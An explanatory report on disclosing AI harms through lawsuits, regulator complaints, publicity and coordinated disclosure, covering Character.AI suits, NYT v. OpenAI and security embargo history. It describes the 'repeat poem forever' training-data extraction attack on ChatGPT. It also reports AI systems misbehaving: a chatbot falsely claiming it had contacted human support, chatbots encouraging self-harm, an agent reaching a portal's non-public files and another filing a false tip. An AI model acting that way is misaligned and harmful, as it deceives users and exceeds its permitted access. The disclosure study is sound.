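# Lawsuits, publicity and private reporting: how outside parties disclose harmful AI behavior

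## What outside parties find, and where they can take it

People who do not work for an AI company often learn things about its models that the company does not know. For example, a user may get dangerous advice, or a researcher may get a chatbot to reveal a stranger's private data. The developer is the company that trains a model and can change its behavior, and an outside party is anyone else who finds or suffers a harm. An outside party can tell the developer privately, publish the finding, complain to a regulator or sue. These choices can affect one another, because a developer that was warned privately can hardly claim in court that nobody had told it. Software security has long-standing conventions for handling such findings, but people disagree about how well they fit AI.

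### One parent, four routes

In 2023 a teenager in East Texas downloaded Character.AI, an app on which users chat with AI personas. Apple's store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months, according to his mother, he was having daily panic attacks, had lost 20 pounds and had cut his arm with a knife in front of his family. She took his phone and found the conversations. She said the chatbot had encouraged him to mutilate himself and had described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 under the name Jane Doe, and Lima-Strong (2025) published her testimony in *Transcript*.

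Outside parties can report harmful behavior to the developer, but some can't find out how. A mother in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son to stop his medication. She had not told OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, because she could not find a phone number. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* includes her complaint and one from a Pennsylvania user, who wrote that ChatGPT had claimed to be contacting human support every hour but later said it had contacted nobody. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many AI researchers also did not know which reporting channels existed.

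Publishing reaches more people than a private report. Doe said she found the courage to act when she learned about Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. But publicity exposes the child, and Doe stayed anonymous for most of a year to protect her family's privacy.

Anyone can complain to the FTC for free, but few people do. Gizmodo asked the agency for a year of complaints about ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users, and received 93, some of them about canceling subscriptions. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not verify the stories. The agency looks for patterns in complaints and does not resolve individual cases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that individual reports help discover harms, and that aggregating the reports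 makes it possible to act on them.

Doe hired lawyers and, in late 2024, sued Character.AI's parent company, its founders and Google, which licenses its technology. The company replied that her son, at 15, had accepted terms of service that capped its liability at $100 and sent disputes to private arbitration. Doe explained in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the arbitrator took ten months to rule that the clause did not bind a minor, and the case then returned to court. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) lists a case among them whose facts match Doe's. The companies admitted no liability and did not disclose the terms, and no jury has weighed her allegations.

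### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

The most sensible route for disclosure depends partly on what the outside party has found. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues use *flaw* as the broadest term. It covers any condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An *incident* is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that could lead to an incident. The term comes from security, where it generally means a weakness that an attacker could exploit. *Behavioral harm* is harm that comes from what a model says or does, rather than from a break-in to the computers that run it.

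A researcher might find a prompt that makes a chatbot print a stranger's phone number from its training data. That is a flaw and also a vulnerability, since anyone who learns the wording can use it on purpose. It becomes an incident once real data comes out, which may well happen during the test. The researcher can write the prompt down, the developer can run it, and both can check afterwards whether a repair works. Publishing the prompt early would give it to attackers. Some privacy leaks require no attack. One of the FTC complaints that FedScoop (2025) published was about shared ChatGPT conversations that search engines could index and that users could withdraw only one link at a time.

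A chatbot that feeds a delusion is much harder to write up. A Virginia user in their sixties told the FTC that over several weeks ChatGPT had produced stories of surveillance and assassination, and had sometimes said yes when asked whether they were real. If the account is accurate, this was an incident and a behavioral harm, with a flaw behind it. "Vulnerability" is a poor word for it because there is no attacker and the person typing is the victim. There is also no single prompt to send in. A complainant in Washington State counted 71 exchanges over 57 minutes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, makes the same point about the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user: a conversation can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so a check on each output can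 miss it.

Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by operating software, can harm people who never used the product. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The portal presumably had a vulnerability, which was the Australian government's responsibility to repair, while OpenAI was responsible for the flaw in its agent. The entry was an incident, and any harm from it was behavioral, since nobody had broken into OpenAI's computers.

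An agent can also do damage on a website with no weakness. A tip form, for example, has to accept tips from strangers. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia while performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

When an AI agent causes harm, the developer may know before the victim does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to June 18 and OpenAI's notice to the responsible agency to September 10, twelve weeks later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases on government sites. Anthropic notified each agency but did not name them, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in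 their systems.

Definitions of an AI "incident" still vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, as does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares such definitions with legal ones. The European Union's AI Act counts a death as a "serious incident" even if an AI system led to it only indirectly. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, has a much narrower category centered on catastrophic risk, stolen model weights and loss of control. A single suicide after months of chatbot conversation would most likely not qualify under SB 53.

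### Who the outside parties are and what they want

Developers' automated monitors miss many problems. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that humans reported 38.3% of the incidents in a set of generative AI cloud services. Developers may not notice harms that build up slowly across many people until someone affected reports them.

Users mostly want the behavior to stop and someone to admit it happened. The Virginia complainant asked for an investigation of the chat logs, contact from a human at OpenAI, a written acknowledgment and compensation. Families want these things too, and they want other children protected. Doe said testifying would be worth it if it saved one life. Garcia also wanted her son's last messages, which only the company could give her and which she said it was withholding as trade secrets.

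Some victims have no relationship with the developer. In 2023, as Jiao and colleagues recount, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates who had never opened it.

Academics want a finding they can publish under their own names, and they need to keep their access to the model afterwards. Security researchers also want credit, and often money. Many companies pay them through a bug bounty, a program that rewards reports within a scope the company sets. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that developers often limit that scope to security flaws, so someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm may not get paid.

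A journalist wants a story and documents to support it. Gizmodo has been requesting FTC complaints for years, on subjects from dog-sitting apps to genetic testing, and publishes when it sees a pattern. Waiting a long time for the developer to fix the problem is bad for a reporter, because a rival may publish first.

Campaign groups use individual cases as evidence that rules should change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) filed a formal complaint about OpenAI with the FTC. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group whose representative testified alongside Doe, relies more on surveys. It found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions.

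Plaintiffs' lawyers in injury cases usually take a share of whatever the client recovers. They also want precedents that make later cases easier, and some care more about precedent than fees. Tech Justice Law (2026), a public-interest group, announced three new suits against OpenAI on one day in October. The interests of lawyer and client can conflict, because a settlement pays the family but sets no precedent. A settlement can also change the lawyers' relationship with the company. ABC17 News reported that days after the Character.AI settlements became public, the company and the plaintiffs' law firm issued a joint statement about working together on youth safety.

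An attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, can sue on behalf of the public. Voters elect most of them, and protecting children is popular, so they have a political incentive to bring cases about harm to children. Legislators have a similar incentive to take up the issue. The day after Doe testified, Senator Josh Hawley's office quoted her in a press release, *ICYMI* (2025), with a headline about Hawley exposing AI chatbots.

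Mixed motives influence which harms become known, even though they don't make a report false. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes this filtering as a funnel. A harm must be detectable, someone must recognize AI as the cause, a record must survive and reach someone who reports it, and a database must pick up the report. Sudden, dramatic harms to vocal, well-resourced English speakers get through most easily. The paper's hypothetical example at the other extreme is a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

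### The minimum of law

Most of the families' suits combine a few standard claims, often including both negligence and product liability. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused an injury. A product liability claim alleges a fault in the product, such as a defective design or a missing warning. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a product liability suit by a North Carolina couple who say that Google negligently put a dangerous version of its Gemini AI on school-issued laptops, and that Gemini coached their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues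 that courts cannot know enough to weigh the full consequences of strict liability, and that it could discourage systems whose benefits are large but hard to see.

States can also sue under their consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. An attorney general can bring such a case without an injured client and ask for civil penalties and a court order to change the product. These cases often concern how a product was marketed. Doe's complaint that Character.AI sold itself as "fun and safe" is that kind of claim.

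Private reports matter in litigation because they can establish notice, which means that a company knew, or should have known, of a danger. A warning that arrived before the injury makes negligence easier to prove. If the company read it and did nothing, the warning may also support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish conscious disregard for others' safety. A report meant to help a developer fix a flaw can therefore become evidence for a later plaintiff if the developer doesn't fix it. Wei and Heim found a similar tension across nine safety-critical industries. Few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine tend not to volunteer information.

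Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Few outside parties have any other way to force a developer to hand over its internal records. Developers can use discovery too. Character.AI made Doe's son sit for a deposition while he was in residential psychiatric care, and then, according to her written answers, asked no more than ten minutes of questions. Courts can also keep what discovery turns up confidential. When Garcia testified, her lawyers had read her son's final messages, but she had not. If a case settles, the family gets paid without the risk of a trial, but the public may never see the documents.

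People hold four main positions on which route should come first. Some think outside parties should tell the developer, as security researchers do, because only the developer can repair the model. Others would sue, complain or publish first. Senator Dick Durbin told the hearing that letting victims sue is the quickest remedy, and Doe wrote in answers to written questions that developers take more care over copyright than over self-harm because of legal risk. Longpre and Appel want an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, pass them to every affected developer and time their publication. Still others want reports to go to government, with a legal duty to report the worst incidents. The disagreement is over whether fear of liability makes developers ignore reports, whether fear of legal action keeps outside parties from reporting, whether people can report and fix harmful behavior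 as they do a software bug, and which route gets harms fixed sooner.

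## The case for telling the developer first

One reason to tell the developer first is that the developer can fix the flaw. If a chatbot prints strangers' phone numbers, a user can stop using it and a newspaper can warn its readers, but the chatbot will keep printing them until the company retrains the model or filters its output. Publishing the flaw also alerts people who want to exploit it, and they may act before the company does. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* makes both points about ordinary software. People outside the company that supplies the software can also find its weaknesses, but the company provides the fixes. Knowledge of a weakness helps adversaries if the people running the software have no way to protect themselves.

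Security researchers call the resulting practice coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, stays silent for an agreed period (the embargo) to allow time for a fix, and then publishes. Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* contrasts this with "full disclosure", in which the finder gives everyone, including the company, the details at the same time.

Early publication may be more dangerous for AI models than for ordinary software. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, argues that publishing an unfixed software bug helps attackers little, because the bug is usually only one step in a longer attack and making it work reliably takes skill and money. Using a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block) often takes only copying and pasting. But publication is unlikely to help attackers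 when the problem is a chatbot agreeing with users' delusions, and a public warning might help those users' families.

### From secrecy to deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, when the Morris worm crippled thousands of computers on the internet. In its first years it mostly waited for a vendor's fix before warning the public, and its advisories gave few technical details. Vendors had little reason to fix a flaw quickly while hardly anyone else knew about it.

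Many system administrators disliked this arrangement, and in 1993 some of them began sharing details of flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs* describes a member's post about a flaw that CERT had covered in an advisory. A University of Florida mathematician replied that the post was "exactly the information I wanted to see without a bunch of legal noise". Supporters of full disclosure said that attackers already knew many of the methods described, and that administrators needed the details to test and defend their machines. Opponents said that publishing the details helped attackers.

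Some vendors responded with legal threats. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened the group SnoSoft under US copyright law after someone connected with it posted code that attacked one of the company's operating systems. In 2005 Cisco went to court over a conference talk about flaws in its routers.

Other vendors got faster at releasing fixes. Weld Pond, a member of the hacker group L0pht, wrote in an answer published by ZDNet that Microsoft and Lotus had lately been fixing the flaws he reported in only two weeks. He thought it made sense to report to large vendors before going public because they had adjusted to people speaking freely about security on the internet and had learned that finders would otherwise publish.

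In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of normally publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing a technical standard. It would not distribute exploits (working attack methods) because it thought they helped fewer people than they hurt. It would publish unpatched flaws because, it said, people who found flaws and saw no responsible publication often felt they had to go public themselves to coerce the vendor. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reported a recent case in which the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski publicized a hole in Internet Explorer after giving Microsoft 24 hours.

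Some people still thought 45 days was too long. Alan Paller, a security trainer quoted by Government Technology, said the wait helped "the bad guys", who did not need that long. He also thought CERT could not satisfy both sides. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day period.

Standards bodies and governments later adopted the practice. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014 and revised in 2018, advises vendors on receiving reports and publishing advisories, but it does not set the length of the embargo. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further for products with digital elements. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed September 11, 2026 as the start of the Act's reporting duties and told manufacturers to have a disclosure policy ready, along with a way to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

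The best-known deadline is that of Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days, and by July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* recalls a 2015 dispute in which Microsoft objected that the rule was too rigid. Project Zero, which had seen a deadline run out two days before a vendor's scheduled monthly update, then began allowing up to 14 extra days to vendors that committed to ship a fix in that time.

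Bug bounties gave finders a financial reason to report privately. Netscape offered one in 1995, Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, and firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run programs for other companies, including OpenAI, which uses Bugcrowd. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting that ChatGPT had leaked one user's private data to another. According to Uzonyi, the first assessment was wrong, partly because it is hard to tell a real leak from data the model made up. The program later reopened the report, gave it top priority and paid $2,000. Reports made through bounty programs still need a deadline, since many programs forbid finders to publish without the company's consent.

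### One report from start to finish

A flaw that Project Zero found in Apple's system libraries in 2026 shows how the process works when it goes well. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* gives the main dates.

- **February 27:** Project Zero reported the flaw to Apple. Its reports contain a detailed technical description and state the deadline, which in this case was May 28.
- **Early March:** Within about a week of a report, the team names the vendor and product in public, with the deadline but no technical details. Willis (2025) introduced this step mainly for companies that build other firms' code into their own products, and that may not know a fix is on its way.
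- **March to May:** Apple had to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it was, and write and test a patch. Project Zero's researchers offer to check patches, because some first attempts are incomplete or create a new vulnerability.
- **May 11:** Apple released the fix, 73 days after the report.
- **By June 10:** Under the rules then in force, Project Zero would open the full report to the public 30 days after the fix. The delay gave people time to install the update.

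Other reports from the same day went less smoothly. Project Zero sent Imagination, which designs graphics chips, three reports about its PowerVR line. Imagination fixed two of the flaws in 84 days and the third in 101. On November 3, six of the team's 2026 reports were past their deadline without a fix, and five of those were about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

A deadline makes private reporting credible. Without one, a vendor can thank the finder and do nothing, and the finder has to decide how long to wait. Going public then can look like a betrayal or an attempt at extortion. If the first message sets a date, the vendor knows the consequences of delay, and the finder has less to negotiate. Outsiders also know that the secrecy will end. Project Zero has extended its deadline in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. One was Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws, which took 216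 days. If a vendor refuses to fix a bug, the team publishes it without waiting for the deadline, so a company cannot keep a report quiet by denying that it matters.

An embargo also depends on nobody else finding the flaw, and AI has made it much more likely that someone will. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers can use the same kind of tools. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which defeats the purpose of holding back details after a fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) therefore announced a simpler rule on November 13. Project Zero will publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, and will shorten that deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It will no longer give vendors a grace period or allow extra time for users to install a patch.

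Vendors had warned Project Zero that a very short deadline would push its bugs ahead of more serious ones reported by others, and that companies with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero phased in the change partly for these reasons.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws, and 45 for the rest. The company has seen separate parties find the same bug more often. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator.

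Shorter deadlines will not help if nobody has time to write the fixes. As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Some of the reports were only days old, but volunteers maintain many such projects and cannot easily hire more staff. Developers of leading AI models are better able to meet a deadline. So far, though, Anthropic's 30-day limit applies only to reports it sends, and a separate policy covers reports from outsiders about its own systems.

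### The ChatGPT data leak of 2023

Researchers have also applied the 90-day embargo to an AI model. On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt ended in "poem poem poem". He and his colleagues did not know why until July 31, when they found that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data. Long passages of its output matched The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models.

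In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe an attack on ChatGPT that they call "silly". They asked the model to repeat the word "poem" forever. After a while it stopped and began to produce other text, some of it copied from the web pages it was trained on. One example contained a real person's email address and phone number. To check that the model was not inventing the text, they compared the output with nine terabytes of web text and counted a match only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row were identical. They recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200 in fees, and they estimated that a bigger budget would yield over ten times as much.

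The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on August 30 and published it 90 days later, on November 28. ChatGPT refused the prompt when 404 Media tried it after publication (*Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*). Had the team published in August, anyone could have pasted the prompt into ChatGPT and collected strangers' contact details. This is one of the strongest cases in AI for telling the developer first, because the people whose details were at risk had no way to protect themselves and depended on OpenAI to do it.

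However, several other researchers independently found the same trick in early August, before the team had told OpenAI about it, and at least one described it on Twitter. They did not realize that the text was training data, and the embargo would have protected nobody if one of them had.

The repair was also narrow. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's blog post, distinguishes an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. Refusing to repeat a word forever blocks the exploit. The vulnerability is that the model has memorized part of its training data and can be made to reveal it, possibly with a different prompt. The fix may not have reached every copy of the model either. A writer for The Decoder reported in *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* that the attack still had some effect on a version Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud. An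 embargo gives the developer time to make a thorough repair, but outside parties who want one have to test whether the developer made it.

The finders' professional standing probably helped. Seven of the ten authors were affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a draft paper from them was hard for OpenAI to ignore. A parent who writes to a support address has no paper to publish and usually no deadline to set.

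### Adapting the norm to AI

Two groups of researchers have tried to give ordinary finders a similar standing. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure" in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*. The main catalog of software vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a biased hiring model may damage none of these. Cattell and colleagues therefore defined a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". This is narrower than the later definition by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, because it depends on what the developer has written down.

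The developer would publish a model card, a document that describes what the system is for, how well it should perform, and which known problems the developer does not expect to solve soon. A finder would then submit inputs, the resulting outputs, and an argument that those outputs contradict the card. For example, if a companion app's card promised conversation safe for children, chats that encourage a child to self-harm would clearly contradict it.

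The developer would first check that the examples support the claim and then decide whether the behavior violates the card. It could reject a report on statistical grounds, since models make mistakes and one missed spam email proves little. Some outputs would count even if they happened once, and Cattell and colleagues give the example of Google's image software labeling a Black person a gorilla. A finder whose report was rejected could appeal to an independent panel with access to the company's confidential data. In ordinary software disclosure, the finder's main recourse after a rejection is to publish.

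The proposal's obvious weakness is that the developer writes the card. A company could leave out any promise about self-harm and then reject reports about it as out of scope. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that many models have no public card and that existing cards vary widely. The appeal panel hears disputes over rejected reports, so it also would not help when a developer accepts a report and then takes a year to act on it.

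*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, relies less on the developer's own description of its model. According to a summary by Longpre and Appel, the paper proposes a standard report form that would ask for the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For harmful outputs, the finder should also say how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so without that figure, an engineer who tries a prompt once and sees a harmless answer could close the report.

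Under Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), finders would also have duties, including doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly. In return, developers would offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. They would also run reporting programs that cover more than security, accept anonymous reports and let the finder follow the repair. Many companies provide only an email address, which does not allow this. Longpre told Stanford HAI that reports now tend to either disappear into a developer's inbox or become public shaming on social media, and that neither ensures a fix. He pointed out that software companies once did not want to hear about security bugs either.

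People from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd helped write the paper, so the plan has some support in the industry. Two of those companies sell the kind of reporting program the plan recommends. Longpre and Appel's summary sets no standard deadline for a fix and leaves the timing for sensitive flaws to the clearinghouse they propose. Until that exists, people who find flaws have to set their own deadlines, as Nasr and colleagues did.

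### Notice before a lawsuit

Some laws also require the injured person, or the state, to warn a company before suing it. These laws differ in what the company has to do and what happens if it ignores the warning.

California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which covers a list of deceptive practices in consumer sales, requires a consumer to notify the company in writing at least 30 days before suing for damages. The notice must describe the violation and demand a remedy. If the company provides an appropriate remedy within 30 days of receiving the notice, or agrees to provide one within a reasonable time, the consumer cannot sue for damages under the act. To stop a class action, the company must also make reasonable efforts to find other affected customers, offer them a remedy on request and end the practice. A consumer who only wants a court order to stop the practice can sue without notice.

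Chapter 93A of the Massachusetts General Laws, the state's consumer protection law, also requires a consumer to send a written demand 30 days before suing, unless the company has no place of business or no assets in the state. If the company makes a reasonable written offer within 30 days and the consumer turns it down, the court can limit the award to that offer. If the company refuses the demand in bad faith, and knew or should have known that it had broken the law, the court must award at least double damages and may award triple. The demand works like a disclosure deadline, since ignoring it can cost the company more than answering it. The Massachusetts attorney general usually has to give only five days' notice.

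The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is the only one of the three written for AI. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to avoid a suit by fixing the violation, documenting the fix and changing its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. The act also gives a company a defense if it discovers a violation through its own testing or feedback from someone else, which gives companies a reason to read outside reports.

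These laws do not stop a consumer from publishing a demand letter the day it is sent, and a company may satisfy an individual claim with a refund and leave the model unchanged. They also do not cover the negligence and product liability claims at the center of the families' suits, which generally require no advance notice.

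## The case for suing, complaining or publishing first

A private report lets the developer decide whether to repair the flaw, whether to compensate anyone and how much to admit. The main argument for suing first is that a court can compel a company to act on each of these. People who would publish first care more about other users. Once those users hear of a danger, they can protect themselves, for instance by deleting an app from a child's phone, even if the developer never replies.

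### What a lawsuit can win

Fixing a chatbot does not help someone it has already hurt, but a settlement or judgment can compensate them for the injury. Doe's son needed residential psychiatric care. Even a bounty program that covered self-harm would have paid Doe for her information, not for his treatment.

Liability also gives the developer a reason to prevent future injuries. A company that keeps the revenue from an engaging chatbot while families pay for the harm will tend to spend too little on safety. If the company expects to pay, it saves money by preventing harm wherever prevention is cheaper. The sums can be large, and according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every US state.

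Discovery can force a developer to hand over internal records that it would never share in reply to a bug report. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and some of OpenAI's internal messages became public through that case in September 2026. In one message, the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). The message is useful to the plaintiffs because OpenAI argues in court that training its models has done the publishers no harm that copyright law recognizes.

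However, plaintiffs who win a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant can pay. Character.AI's parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company reorganizes or sells itself under a court's supervision, on October 12, 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million for the company's assets. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Chapter 11 automatically pauses most private suits, and people with injury claims are paid after any secured lenders. Families who had not settled by then may recover little from the company even if they win. That risk may be one reason lawyers for several families also sued Google.

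### Why litigants keep quiet before they file

A chatbot runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can change it overnight. A repair protects other users, but it may also leave a plaintiff unable to show a jury the behavior that caused the injury. After a car crash, by contrast, an injured driver's lawyer can keep the wrecked car and have an engineer examine it years later.

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI illustrates the difficulty. The *Complaint* (2026) by Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman names the company and its two founders as defendants. It was the first state suit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The version Coleman filed in January had many specific allegations blacked out. In October he filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz (2026) describes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged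 users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The unredacted version cites 2025 conversations in which one chatbot told a user unhappy about their appearance to starve, and another encouraged someone thinking of cutting themselves.

The next day, Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reported trying the app and failing to reproduce any of this. By then, Character.AI had restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis.

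One reporter's failed attempt is weak evidence that the flaw is gone, because a chatbot's answers vary and Character.AI has many personas. Kentucky also has transcripts, so it does not need a live demonstration. But Horwitz notes that it is unclear how the chats arose. The company could argue that someone provoked the chatbot, and it is now harder to test whether an ordinary user would have received the same replies. A family without a record of the conversations would be much worse off than Kentucky.

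A plaintiff who sends examples to the developer early also reveals which accounts, prompts and dates the case depends on. The developer can then search its logs, prepare an explanation and perhaps suspend the accounts. If its terms of service require arbitration, it can try to move the dispute there before the plaintiff has picked a court.

A private report would also do little for most injured people's own cases, because a letter sent after the injury cannot show that the company had notice before it. Earlier warnings from other people are more useful to a plaintiff. Kentucky's complaint, for example, cites a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help center that a chatbot had urged them to throw themselves off a bridge. Anyone a Character.AI chatbot treated the same way later that year could use the email as evidence that the company knew. More private reporting would therefore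 help injured people as a group, even though each person gains little from their own report.

### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The best-documented dispute over a plaintiff's silence is about copied newspaper articles. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them almost word for word, which engineers call regurgitation. Nasr and colleagues had reported a closely related flaw to OpenAI that August and waited 90 days before publishing.

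OpenAI complained that the Times had given it no such chance. In a blog post twelve days after the suit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the two sides had been negotiating a partnership as late as December 19. The company said the Times had mentioned seeing some regurgitation but had "repeatedly refused to share any examples". OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug" and said it had promised to investigate and fix any problems. To show its good faith, it cited a ChatGPT feature it had taken down in July 2023, immediately after learning that the feature could reproduce web content.

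Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI had conceded in the post that it used the newspaper's work to build ChatGPT. In the remarks Metz (2024) quotes in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*, Crosby did not say why the Times had held back its examples. It probably did so because a fix would not have given it what it wanted. OpenAI could have blocked the outputs, but it would still have trained its models on the articles, and the outputs were some of the Times's best evidence that it had.

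In February 2024 OpenAI went further and told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the Times had exploited a bug that OpenAI had pledged to fix, needed tens of thousands of attempts and fed ChatGPT parts of the articles it wanted back, in breach of the terms of use. Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* also includes Crosby's answer that the Times had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. In March the Times told the court that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to make the model recite it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) quotes the Times's complaint that OpenAI was acting as if detecting a theft were the wrongdoing.

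The Times's examples helped it in court, at least at first. OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to dismiss a claim of contributory infringement, which means helping others to infringe. Stein refused in April 2025, partly because the Times had supplied "more than 100 pages of examples", according to MLex's *News outlets' examples of alleged infringement sustain copyright claims, US judge finds* (2025). He also rejected the argument that the Times, as a "sophisticated publisher", should have acted sooner. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) explains that OpenAI could not show the Times had known of the infringement earlier. The Supreme Court later narrowed contributory infringement in a case between Cox and Sony, and the news publishers dropped that claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026)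 reports that Stein refused to let them add a new one in August 2026. Their claims that OpenAI itself infringed remain.

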